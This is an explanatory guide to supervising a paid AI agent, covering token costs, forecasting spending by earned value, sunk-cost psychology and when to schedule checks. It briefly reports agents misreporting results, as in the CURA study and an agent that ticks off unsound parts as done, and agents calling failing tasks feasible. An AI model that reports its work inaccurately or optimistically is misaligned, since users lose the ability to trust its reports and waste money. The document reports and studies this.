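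An error spread evenly through the records is harder to see. Suppose customers return 4% of sales by value every month, and the agent adds these refunds to sales instead of subtracting them. For every 100 in sales, it records 104 instead of 96, so each month's total is about 8% too high. A chart would still peak in December, as she expects. But she would see the difference if she compared one month's total with her accounts.

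## What do the time and money spent say about progress?

An agent's running time and bill are signs of progress that don't depend on the agent's own account of its work. But they don't show what the run has produced, which the user needs to know.

Time spent is a weaker sign of progress than money spent, because an agent may spend much of a run waiting. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, agents didn't use up their budgets, probably because training runs took up hours of their available time. An agent is probably waiting if hours pass and its spending doesn't rise. Rising spending shows that the agent is working, but it may not be making progress.

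### Why do later steps cost more?

Because the harness resends the context on every turn, the total amount of text the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Text the model has already read costs less because caching reuses the work of processing it. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5's prices at the time of the study as $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output.

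Suppose again that each turn adds 2,000 tokens. A hundred turns involve 10.1 million tokens of reading, of which 0.2 million are new and 9.9 million are repeats. At full price, the reading would cost $12.63. With caching it costs

0.2 × $1.25 + 9.9 × $0.125 = $1.49.

Caching cuts this bill by 88%, but the cost still grows faster than the number of turns. A 200-turn run costs $5.48, which is 3.7 times as much as a 100-turn run.

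A document also costs more the earlier the agent opens it. According to *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), if part of a run adds *g* tokens to the context and *n* calls to the model follow, those calls read *ng* extra tokens in total. A 10,000-token sales file opened at turn 20 of 100 and kept in the context adds 800,000 tokens of later reading.

Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report that they built their study, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, with Claude Code over eight days in August 2026. In 3,610 turns, the agent read 1.66 billion tokens, 97.1% of them from the cache, and wrote 3.8 million. The researchers worked alongside the agent, so it did not run unattended for the eight days, but the figures show that rereading can account for most of the tokens used in a long job.

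A sudden jump in spending can come from ordinary work. In one run that Bai and colleagues traced step by step, the cost of rereading rose steadily, while the jumps came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote its final summary.

Token totals can mislead a user who is trying to save money, so the dollar figure is the better guide when a product shows both. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) points out that two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in cost, because cached tokens are much cheaper. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, since the agent used extra turns to recover what was missing.

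### How much does the same job vary in cost?

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. On average, a model's most expensive run on a task cost about twice as much as its cheapest, but total tokens differed by up to 30 times between runs of the same task. The most expensive tasks varied the most from run to run.

Alier Forment and colleagues found a similar spread on a much smaller job. When they repeated the same setup three times, the largest token count was typically 1.5 times the smallest, and 5.4 times at most. A user might therefore treat a twofold difference as normal variation. Although the 30-fold case is a poor basis for planning, it is a reason to set a spending limit.

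People can't easily tell in advance which jobs will be expensive. Professional developers had estimated how long each of the 500 tasks would take a person, and Bai and colleagues compared these ratings with the tokens used. They measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of tasks:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The result was 0.32. If there were no ties, this would mean that the task people thought was harder used more tokens in 66% of pairs and fewer in 34%. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

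Experience with one product may not carry over to another. Alier Forment and colleagues gave the same six-step job to seven harnesses. The median completed run ranged from about 14,700 tokens in one harness to 289,000 in another, a 20-fold difference.

### Does a high bill mean that a run is failing?

Failed runs usually cost more. In the main experiment by Alier Forment and colleagues, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens and the median completed run used 81,510. (Elsewhere the paper gives 170,937 and 83,600, also about double.) But only 6 of 46 runs failed, and all of them did the same small job, which included changing a file and submitting the change for review. None of the failures came from the two cheapest harnesses, so the comparison is partly between expensive and cheap harnesses.

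*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found a larger gap across 35 releases of one coding agent, which used an average of 697,700 tokens on unsolved tasks and 258,700 on solved ones. Hard tasks could explain much of this gap, because they take more work and fail more often. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) and *APEX-Accounting* (2026) raise this problem about their own results, on coding and accounting tasks respectively.

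Bai and colleagues held difficulty constant by comparing the four runs of one model on the same task. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then leveled off. When the analysis was based on output tokens, accuracy fell in the most expensive runs. So a run that costs more than usual for its task is no more likely to succeed, but the evidence that it is less likely to succeed is weaker than the raw averages suggest.

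A low bill can also be a bad sign. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip design, Llama 4 Maverick cost almost nothing to run and met none of its eight objectives, perhaps because it gave up early. Opus, the only model to meet most of them, was the cheapest of the three Anthropic models. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that failed runs usually build up longer contexts than successful ones, but the reverse was true for one model, Gemma Instant.

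### Repetition as a warning sign

How an agent spends money may be more informative about its progress than how much it spends. Bai and colleagues found that agents viewed and edited the same files far more often in expensive runs than in cheap ones.

*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent that was looking for young cats in Seattle on a website whose location box already contained "Columbus, OH". The agent typed "Seattle, WA" after the old text instead of replacing it, searched for both, and then kept retyping. A monitor that tracked repeated actions raised an alarm at step 6, ten steps before the test environment ended the run. A monitor based on the model's confidence never raised one, because each attempt looked fine by itself.

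Users could count some repetition themselves. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) defines an action as repetitive if the agent calls the same tool with exactly the same input three or more turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its test samples and another in 28.9%. Warnings about loops and other trouble can come early enough to save money. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered such a warning used an average of 47–64% of their tokens after the first warning.

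But agents also repeat themselves when they are succeeding. Bai and colleagues found that, on the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, around half of the more expensive models' file actions were repeats. An agent that edits a file, tests it and edits it again may be working sensibly.

Other agents fail without repeating themselves. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-using agents. One failed by repeating itself, while the other misreported its results after runs that appeared to go well. For the second agent, the amount of text it wrote predicted failure better than repetition did.

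An agent can also keep trying new ways around an obstacle that it can't get past. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge mark the parts of a run that could be removed without losing useful work. The judge marked about 18% of output tokens across models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Most of this was exploration that led nowhere, and some was fetching the same information twice. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents kept retrying installations and looking for other routes. They wrote much more, but the judge marked a smaller share as waste because each attempt seemed reasonable. A shop owner reading the trace could make the same mistake, so she should look for recurring obstacles as well as repeated commands.

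### Can an agent forecast its own bill?

Bai and colleagues asked agents to estimate their token use before starting a task, and let them inspect the code and run commands first. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model's estimates tended to be too low. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, although GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

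Agents' forecasts are also too optimistic partway through a run. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded runs by five models in four settings, including software tasks and a simulated warehouse. It then replayed each run and, at every step, asked the same model to estimate a range for the remaining cost or report that the task was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, forecasts were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, agents still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

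Still, an agent that says its task is impossible is worth checking on. Stopping each run at the first such statement would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The models predate the summer of 2026, and some of the tasks were tiny, so these figures may not hold for a five-day run.

Forecasts improve when they use data from the run so far. Ouyang and colleagues built a statistical program that learns from past runs and needs no extra calls to the model. Before a run began, its average error was about 2% higher than that of the best competing method for each case. Once the run was under way, its forecasts of the remaining cost had 28% less error than the best competitor's. In the warehouse test, simply projecting the spending so far at a constant rate was often as accurate as the agents' own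 cost forecasts.

### Comparing the money spent with the work done

Project managers use a standard method called earned value to extrapolate from both spending and results. *What EVM Is*, from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates it with a railway contract for four miles of track in four weeks at $4 million. After three weeks, the builders have spent only $2 million but laid just one mile. At that rate, the full four miles will cost $8 million and take 12 weeks.

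Earned value is the budget for the work that is finished, whatever that work actually cost. Dividing it by the money spent gives the cost index:

cost index = earned value / money spent.

If the rest of the work runs over or under its budget at the same rate, then

forecast total = money spent + (budget − earned value) / cost index = budget / cost index.

Suppose the shop owner has spent $220 of her $400 budget. The agent reports seven of the ten parts done, and her checks have confirmed four. Each part has a budget of $40, so the four confirmed parts give an earned value of $160, a cost index of 160/220 = 0.73, and a forecast total of $550. If she counted all seven reported parts, the forecast would be about $314.

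The difference comes from the three parts that she hasn't checked, which may well be sound:

| Parts that are sound | Earned value | Cost index | Forecast total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (confirmed) | $160 | 0.73 | $550 |
| 5 | $200 | 0.91 | $440 |
| 6 | $240 | 1.09 | $367 |
| 7 (reported) | $280 | 1.27 | $314 |

The forecast stays within $400 only if at least six parts are sound, so at least two of the three unchecked parts have to pass. She would learn more from checking those three than from studying the bill. The section "When should a user stop paying, and why do people go on?" covers what she should do if they fail.

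GAO's *Project Future Performance* describes testing a contractor's optimism by dividing the remaining work by the remaining money. If only the parts she has confirmed count as done, this gives 240/180 = 1.33. To finish within budget, the agent would have to deliver $1.33 of budgeted work for each remaining dollar, up from $0.73 per dollar so far. She would want a good reason to expect that, such as evidence that the unchecked parts are nearly right.

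She can estimate time the same way. If three of her five days have passed and four of the ten parts are confirmed, the whole job would take 3 × 10/4 = 7.5 days at that rate.

### When does the forecast fail?

The calculation is least reliable when the parts are unequal. Suppose the four confirmed parts were easy cleaning jobs that should have had budgets of $25 each, and the other six should have had $50 each. The earned value is then $100 instead of $160, and the forecast total rises from $550 to $880.

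GAO's *EVM Process* describes giving each milestone its own weight, but warns that putting too much of the budget on early tasks can hide problems until it is too late to fix them. A non-expert may have little idea which parts are hard, so she should treat the forecast as a rough range.

Late work may also be harder than early work, even when the budget doesn't show it. GAO reports that once a program is 20% complete, its cost index usually moves by less than 10% and tends to get worse, so a forecast based on it is often a best case. But studies cited in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* found that such forecasts settled within 10% of the final cost only later, when projects were about 50–70% complete. This research covers large government programs, and an agent's run may behave differently.

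Forecasting an agent's total cost from its early turns gives too low a figure, because rereading makes later turns more expensive. In the caching example, the first 100 of 200 turns cost $1.49. Doubling that gives a forecast of $2.98, but the full run costs $5.48. The error is smaller if the harness summarizes old text or starts each part in a fresh conversation.

The forecast can also be too pessimistic. In the runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Bai and colleagues examined, setup and exploration took about 40% of the steps. If the shop owner gives no credit for unfinished parts, this early spending seems to have produced very little. Until she confirms the first part, the cost index is zero, so the formula gives no forecast.

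Earned value can fall if a later check finds an early mistake. If she discovers that two of her four confirmed parts counted refunds as sales, her earned value drops to $80 and the forecast doubles to $1,100, though some of the work may be easy to fix. GAO suggests budgeting for expected rework as a separate item.

She should also keep a copy of the original ten-part list, because if the agent splits finished parts or merges unfinished ones, the share of parts completed can rise without any new work. The calculation also can't detect drift.

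### What caps and alerts can tell a user

A spending alert goes off when spending reaches a set level. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes formal resource limits for agents, gives the example of a warning when use passes 80% of the limit. The shop owner would get this warning at $320 whether the agent had finished three parts or nine. She needs eight sound parts by then to be on budget, so the alert is mainly useful as a reminder to count them.

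Capping a run at a set amount limits the loss if the run is unusually expensive, but reaching the cap doesn't show that the agent was incapable of the job. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent capped at 115,000 output tokens succeeded in 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks. It had used up its budget before writing anything. With double the budget, it succeeded in 32 of 62 runs, and the energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight.

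Four control runs in the same study showed that the outcome depended on the enforced limit. The instructions still gave the agent a budget of 115,000 tokens, but the software allowed 230,000, and all four runs passed. A user who only writes "spend no more than $400" in the request therefore hasn't set a limit that the software will enforce.

Spending may exceed even an enforced cap. The software in *GateTruth* checks the budget between steps, so one long step can overshoot it. Live cost figures may be missing too. *ResearchGym* found in its tests that Claude Code and Codex reported costs only after each turn ended, which ruled out continuous tracking. A user who can't afford to go over $400 would be safer with a somewhat lower cap.

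A cap is less wasteful if the agent prepares for it. *APEX-Accounting* told agents their token budget at the start and the amount remaining at each step. It also told them to submit whatever they had for partial credit if they ran out. The shop owner could ask the agent to give her the cleaned sales records as a finished file before it starts the forecast, so that she has something to use if the money runs out on Thursday.

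## When should a user stop paying, and why do people go on?

Suppose the shop owner checks the three parts the agent had ticked but she hadn't confirmed, and finds that all three are wrong. Four of the ten parts are sound, she has spent $220, and her earned-value forecast for the whole job is $550. Finishing would cost another $330, which is $150 more than she has left in her budget.

Let *V* be what a finished stock forecast would add to what she already has, *p* the chance that the agent delivers it, and *C* the further cost. On average, going on gains her

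*pV* − *C*.

She should go on only if the expected gain from going on is more than zero, which is what she gets by stopping, and more than she could expect from any alternative, such as a restart. If the finished forecast is worth $600 to her and the chance of success is 50%, she would lose $30 on average by going on (0.5 × $600 − $330 = −$30). She would need a 55% chance of success to break even.

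The $220 doesn't appear in this calculation because it is a sunk cost, which no later choice can recover. The answer would be the same if she had spent $20 or $2,000 to reach the same point, with the same prospects and $330 still to pay. But what she learned from spending the money does count. She based her $330 estimate on the cost of the four sound parts, and the three wrong parts are a reason to put the chance of success no higher than one half.

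### Paying for a trial first

She can also buy more information before she decides. Suppose one more part, costing $60, would show reliably whether the rest will succeed. If it goes well, she pays the remaining $270 and gets a forecast worth $600. If it goes badly, she stops and has lost only the $60. On average she gains

0.5 × ($600 − $270) − $60 = $105.

The table compares this with her other options. The figures for a restart are invented, on the assumption that the agent would be more likely to succeed with a fuller request.

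| Option | Further cost | Chance of a finished forecast | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop now | $0 | – | $0 |
| Go on to the end | $330 | 50% | −$30 |
| Restart with a fuller request | $350 | 70% | $70 |
| Pay for a trial, then decide | $60, then $270 if it goes well | 50% | $105 |

No real trial is perfectly reliable. If this one were right 80% of the time, whether the run was going to succeed or fail, its average gain would fall to $45. Below 65%, it would no longer be worth $60. So the owner should choose a part that could plausibly fail and whose result she can judge. For example, she could ask the agent to forecast last December's mug sales from earlier years' sales, then compare the forecast with what she actually sold.

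The trial also helps only if she would stop after a bad result. If she would go on anyway, she is back to losing $30 on average. For fifty years, psychologists have studied whether people stop in such situations, mostly using written business scenarios.

### Do people count money they have already spent?

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students to imagine running an airline company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. A competitor had just begun selling a faster and cheaper one. Some students read that the project was 90% complete and had to decide whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish it. Others read that an employee had just suggested the project and had to decide whether to spend the last $1 million of research funds on it. Other groups judged the same choices for a company that wasn't theirs.

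| Whose company | Would spend the money on a project 90% complete | Would spend it on a new project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student's own | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Someone else's | 37 of 58 (64%) | 2 of 37 (5%) |

These differences are very large for a plane that nobody had much reason to buy, but the students were only answering a questionnaire. Arkes and Blumer therefore also ran an experiment with real money. They sold theater season tickets, randomly assigning buyers to pay the normal price of $15 or get $2 or $7 off. People who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. With only 54 people in the analysis, the early difference was barely significant, and only in a one-tailed test.

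Another of their results is weaker than it looks. Students imagined they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Even so, 33 of 61 chose the expensive one. But in a later version, the students had paid nothing and only learned what each trip was worth, and 44 of 86 still chose the $100 trip. Perhaps some people took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

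Arkes and Blumer think that people go on because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. They also draw on prospect theory, a theory of how people weigh gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. To see how this could change the owner's choice, suppose that a loss feels as bad as its square root, and that a gain feels half as strong as a loss of the same size. If she ignores the $220, going on is an even bet between gaining $270 and losing $330. It feels like

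0.5 × ½√270 − 0.5 × √330 = −5.0,

which is worse than the zero she gets by stopping. If she counts the $220, stopping feels like a certain loss of √220 = 14.8. Going on now means ending either $50 ahead or $550 behind, which feels like

0.5 × ½√50 − 0.5 × √550 = −10.0.

Going on has become the less painful choice, though the bet itself hasn't changed.

Past spending may also distort the estimates that go into the stopping rule, so the owner could follow the rule exactly and still go on because of what she had spent. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those whose project was nearly complete said 41% on average and the others said 34%. The gap is small, but seven points would raise the owner's estimate from 50% to 57% and turn her expected loss of $30 into an expected gain of $12.

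### Does being responsible make it worse?

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. The classic experiment is in Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), in which business students played a financial executive. Half of them chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million for research. The rest learned that someone else had made that choice. All of them then read that the chosen division had done either well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

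Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million of the new money, while those who had inherited the choice gave it about $9 million. Staw proposed that people invest more to justify their own earlier decisions.

This result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Their participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's participants briefly justified their first decision in writing. If escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, this omission could have weakened the effect.

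Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people are responsible for a failing choice. Their participants either reduced the division's funding or split the money about equally. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw.

The broader literature gives more support to the sunk cost effect. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people commit more to a failing course of action when they have already spent more money or time on it. But many of the studies in this literature use hypothetical decisions, and a review of published work can overstate an effect if studies that don't find it are harder to publish. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the evidence from actual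 behavior as limited and inconsistent.

*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) reports one of the better behavioral tests. Participants worked at a task to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People tend to overvalue things simply because they own them, but this explained only about a third of the effect. I think sunk costs influence a minority of people in simple choices with real stakes, and the 85% in the plane story is a poor guide to how often they do.

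The owner has also spent three days waiting and several hours reading the trace and writing corrections. This time and effort may influence her less than the money she has spent. Soman found in 2001 that the sunk cost effect was weaker for time than for money (cited in Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*). Researchers disagree about whether mental effort has this effect at all. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) mention an early positive result that later attempts failed to reproduce.

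### Too close to the end to stop

In the plane story, the project with money already in it was also 90% complete, so the students may have wanted to finish what they had started. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately and found that willingness to continue depended strongly on how complete the project was, and much less on how much it had cost. Researchers call this the completion effect.

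The completion effect seems to matter in software projects too. For *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), Keil, Mann and Rai surveyed information systems auditors and estimated that 30–40% of projects escalate to some degree. The completion effect was among the best of the explanations they tested at distinguishing projects that had escalated from those that hadn't. However, the auditors were describing past projects, and knowing that a project had dragged on may have made them more likely to remember people saying it was nearly done.

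Being close to the end can be a good reason to continue, because little remains to pay. If the owner had only $60 left to pay, with the same even chance of success, continuing would gain her $240 on average. This reason doesn't apply to the airline president, because the remaining cost was about the same in both versions of the story.

An agent's work may be further from finished than it looks. The owner's agent had marked seven parts as done when only four were sound. Nobody has tested this, but if people respond to apparent completion, an agent that ticks off parts too early could encourage its user to keep paying, even if the money she has already spent doesn't sway her.

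### When is it sensible to persist?

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that people who seem to continue because of sunk costs often have good reasons to continue. Past spending can help them judge a project's prospects. They may want a reputation for finishing what they start. Money already spent also limits what they can afford, so the owner might have to reject a $350 restart even though it has better odds.

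Arkes and Blumer discuss waiting for a bus, where continuing can be rational. Suppose a bus comes every 30 minutes and you arrive at a random moment. You should expect to wait 15 minutes. If no bus has come after 20 minutes, you should expect to wait only 5 more, so you have a better reason to stay than when you arrived.

Now suppose there was a 20% chance from the start that the buses weren't running. After 20 minutes without one, the chance that they are running falls from 80% to

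(0.8 × 1/3) / (0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2) = 57%.

Waiting for an agent can be like waiting for a bus. The longer the wait, the sooner the bus should arrive if it is coming, but the less likely it is to be coming at all. Similarly, a job of known length gets closer to its end with each hour, but when an agent keeps failing at the same step, the user has more and more reason to think that the step is impossible. The user has to work out which situation is more likely, and can't tell from the time spent.

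People can also stop too soon. Heath (1995) found that people set mental budgets for projects and may quit when the budget runs out, even if further spending would be worthwhile. They kept spending too long mainly when they had set no budget or found their spending hard to track. Białek and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the reverse in a task that measured their behavior.

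Suppose the owner's run had gone better, and when the $400 ran out it needed only $40 more for a 90% chance of success. Paying would gain her $500 on average, so refusing because she had promised herself to spend no more than $400 would be a larger mistake than continuing the doubtful run, which loses $30 on average.

### Do people keep paying for failing agents?

There seem to be no published experiments on whether people keep paying for an agent's failing run, so applying the older research to agents is an inference. One of the nearest studies is *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several AI models. It found that dissatisfied users often reworded their requests instead of moving to another model. One avoided leaving Google's Gemini because teaching a new model about his hobbies would take too much effort. This could be a sunk-cost effect, but the stopping rule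 would also count the effort of switching.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI mainly to get answers were more likely to skip later tasks. The tasks they skipped were their own work rather than work they had paid a machine to do.

Some features of agents could make escalation more likely. The owner wrote the request herself, so she may feel responsible for the failure. She pays in small amounts that are hard to track. The run also continues by default, so she can escalate without deciding to. Other features could make escalation less likely. A few hundred dollars is much less than an executive's $10 million, no manager is judging her, and she can stop a run without dismissing anyone. It is unknown which of these features matter more.

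### Would the agent advise her to go on?

The owner might ask the agent whether to continue, but models learn from human writing and could have picked up the same habits. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested o4-mini, an OpenAI model, on versions of Staw's task in 6,500 trials.

When the model decided alone, it did the opposite of Staw's students. It gave a failing division $4.65 million of the new $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. In another version, it advised a manager whose earlier investment was failing, and it supported none of 500 proposals to invest more. This may offer the owner little reassurance, because the published figures suggest that the model also supported only 12.6% of proposals to move the money to the other division. It may have been cautious about any plan from that manager.

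The model escalated in two other settings. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. However, the reported averages for these groups are inconsistent. The average share of money going to one division is 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall, which is impossible for two groups of nearly equal size.

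In the last setting, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave that division 69% of the budget on average. The executive's stock options also depended on the division, and there was no comparison group without these pressures, so we can't conclude from this result that past commitment was the cause.

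Later studies of single models found that sunk costs had little or no effect on their decisions. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk-cost effect under any condition. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested the model Jev on an investment question from Arkes and Blumer. In all 2,000 trials, Jev's decision was not to invest, but earlier spending raised the probability it assigned to investing from 1% to about 6–7%.

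These tests all describe a past investment in a few sentences, whereas an agent in a long run has a record of its own failed attempts. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) comes closer to that situation. In the study, agents searched a small collection of invented documents for an answer that required linking four facts. Before each agent started, the researchers filled its record with either ten searches along a path that couldn't lead to the answer or ten neutral searches of about the same length.

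Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to move to a productive path after the dead end. Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell from 87% to 23.5%. The rates for the other seven fell by between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, and these models still switched in more than 80% of trials. Whether the agent's instructions described the earlier work as its own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference, so the cause is probably not a need to justify past choices. Agents may instead be continuing the pattern in their record, much as Arike and colleagues suspected they do when they drift.

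An agent can also give bad advice without any sunk-cost bias. In the runs that Lin and colleagues replayed, agents that went on to fail usually still called the task feasible late in the run. The owner might get a more useful opinion by starting a new conversation without the old record and describing only the sound parts, the faults she found, the remaining cost and what she needs.

### What helps people stop

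Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to stop people from being influenced by them. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to students who were learning about sunk costs in an economics course, and about a third chose the more expensive trip, the same share as among students who had never studied economics. The ski question is an imperfect test, though, as the version with free trips showed.

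Planning in advance to stop and think at a critical point has better support. In three experiments by Doerflinger and colleagues (2017), one with an investment task and two based on poker, such plans made people less likely to stick to a failing course. The owner could decide on Monday that when her spending reaches $220, she will count the sound parts and redo the calculation before paying for more. Because she has committed only to reconsidering, she is less likely than with a fixed limit to abandon a run that needs just another $40. She may still want an enforced cap in case the agent spends faster than she expects. "When should the agent stop for a check?" covers how to choose such points.

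Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in 1992 and favored setting minimum targets in advance and changing course if the project missed them. They also recommended judging managers by how they made a decision rather than by its outcome. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work on accountability, which failed.

Evidence is mixed on whether bringing in a new decision maker reduces escalation, as it should if people escalate to justify their own choices. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records a mixed result for a 2022 replication that tested this idea. In the plane story, students were less willing to continue when the company wasn't theirs, but 64% still would have. People may even honor other people's sunk costs. Białek and colleagues cite research in which participants were more willing to go on eating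 a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

If the owner asks a friend for advice, she might therefore leave out how much she has spent. She could say that an agent would need $330 to finish a forecast worth $600, that three of its last seven parts were wrong, and that it has perhaps an even chance of succeeding. Her question would then be closer to the one about a new project, which most students rejected.

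Seeing a better alternative helps some people switch, but not everyone. Most participants in the lottery experiment by Ronayne and colleagues took the better lottery when they saw it, though nearly a quarter did not. Montealegre and Keil's 2000 study of Denver International Airport describes how problems with an automated baggage system delayed the airport's opening for months. The city brought in an outside consultant and then built a conventional backup system, which let the airport open without waiting for the original project to work. We can't tell from one case which of these changes made the difference. But the owner can do something similar without spending much, by asking her supplier what a forecast would cost before she decides whether to give the agent another $330.

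## When should the agent stop for a check?

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time (0.98^10) and thirty steps 55% of the time. Even at 99% per step, only about 5% of 300-step runs would contain no mistake. These figures assume that mistakes are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Real agents repair some mistakes, but those in Cuadron and Gupta's tests seldom did unless they received a message that something had failed.

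A mistake also takes more work to fix the longer it goes uncorrected. If step 3 of 30 is wrong and every later step builds on it, a user who checks after step 5 has three steps to redo, while one who checks at the end has 28. A checkpoint is a planned point where the agent waits for the user to check its work or invites them to do so. A run needs enough checkpoints to limit rework, but not so many that they waste the user's time.

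### A model of the trade-off

For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use three real agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Six said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take control at any time.

The participants usually followed the same cycle. They compared the result with what they wanted (confirmation). If it was wrong, they checked the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnosis), told the agent how to fix it (correction), and waited while the agent repeated everything from that step on (redoing). In one case, the agent's list of actions showed July 4 as the chosen start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

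The researchers turned this cycle into a formula for the user's expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the job is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *f*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *k* + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.

- *c* is the time the user needs to confirm the result after step *j*.
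- *P* is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, which is the product of their success rates.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the job after step *j*, using the best schedule from there.
- *f*(*m*) is the chance that step *m* is the first wrong one.
- *D*(*m*) is the time to inspect the steps up to and including *m*, *k* is the time to explain the correction, and *R*(*m*) is the time the agent takes to redo steps *m* to *j*.
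- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step onward. It belongs in the formula because redone steps can go wrong again and need another check.

The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time on any schedule.

The researchers find the best schedule by working backwards. The user always checks after the last step, and once that check succeeds, no more time is needed. The program first solves the problem with one step left, then with two, and so on, using each answer in the next calculation.

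### A five-step example

In the researchers' example, the five steps have success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The researchers ignore correction time because the user has to correct the same mistakes on any schedule.

Suppose the user has confirmed four steps. The check after step 5 takes one unit. There is a 15% chance of finding a mistake, which takes one unit to inspect and one to redo, and the user is then back where they started. So

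*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4)),

which gives 1.3/0.85 = 1.5 units. A user who has confirmed three steps could check after both step 4 and step 5, which takes 3.1 units on average, or only after step 5, which takes 2.4. The single check is better. Working back to the start gives the full schedule:

| Steps confirmed so far | Best next check | Expected time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
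| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.5 |

If no check finds an error, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. This schedule takes 7.5 units on average, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The first two steps are the least reliable, so it makes sense to check them before building on them. If the user finds that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, only one step is confirmed, and the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5.

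### Did the checks save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university, who supervised scripted agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent made a mistake at the same point both times.

The model's checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Almost all of the benefit came from early mistakes, where the checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They saved 2% when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average because it covered fewer steps.

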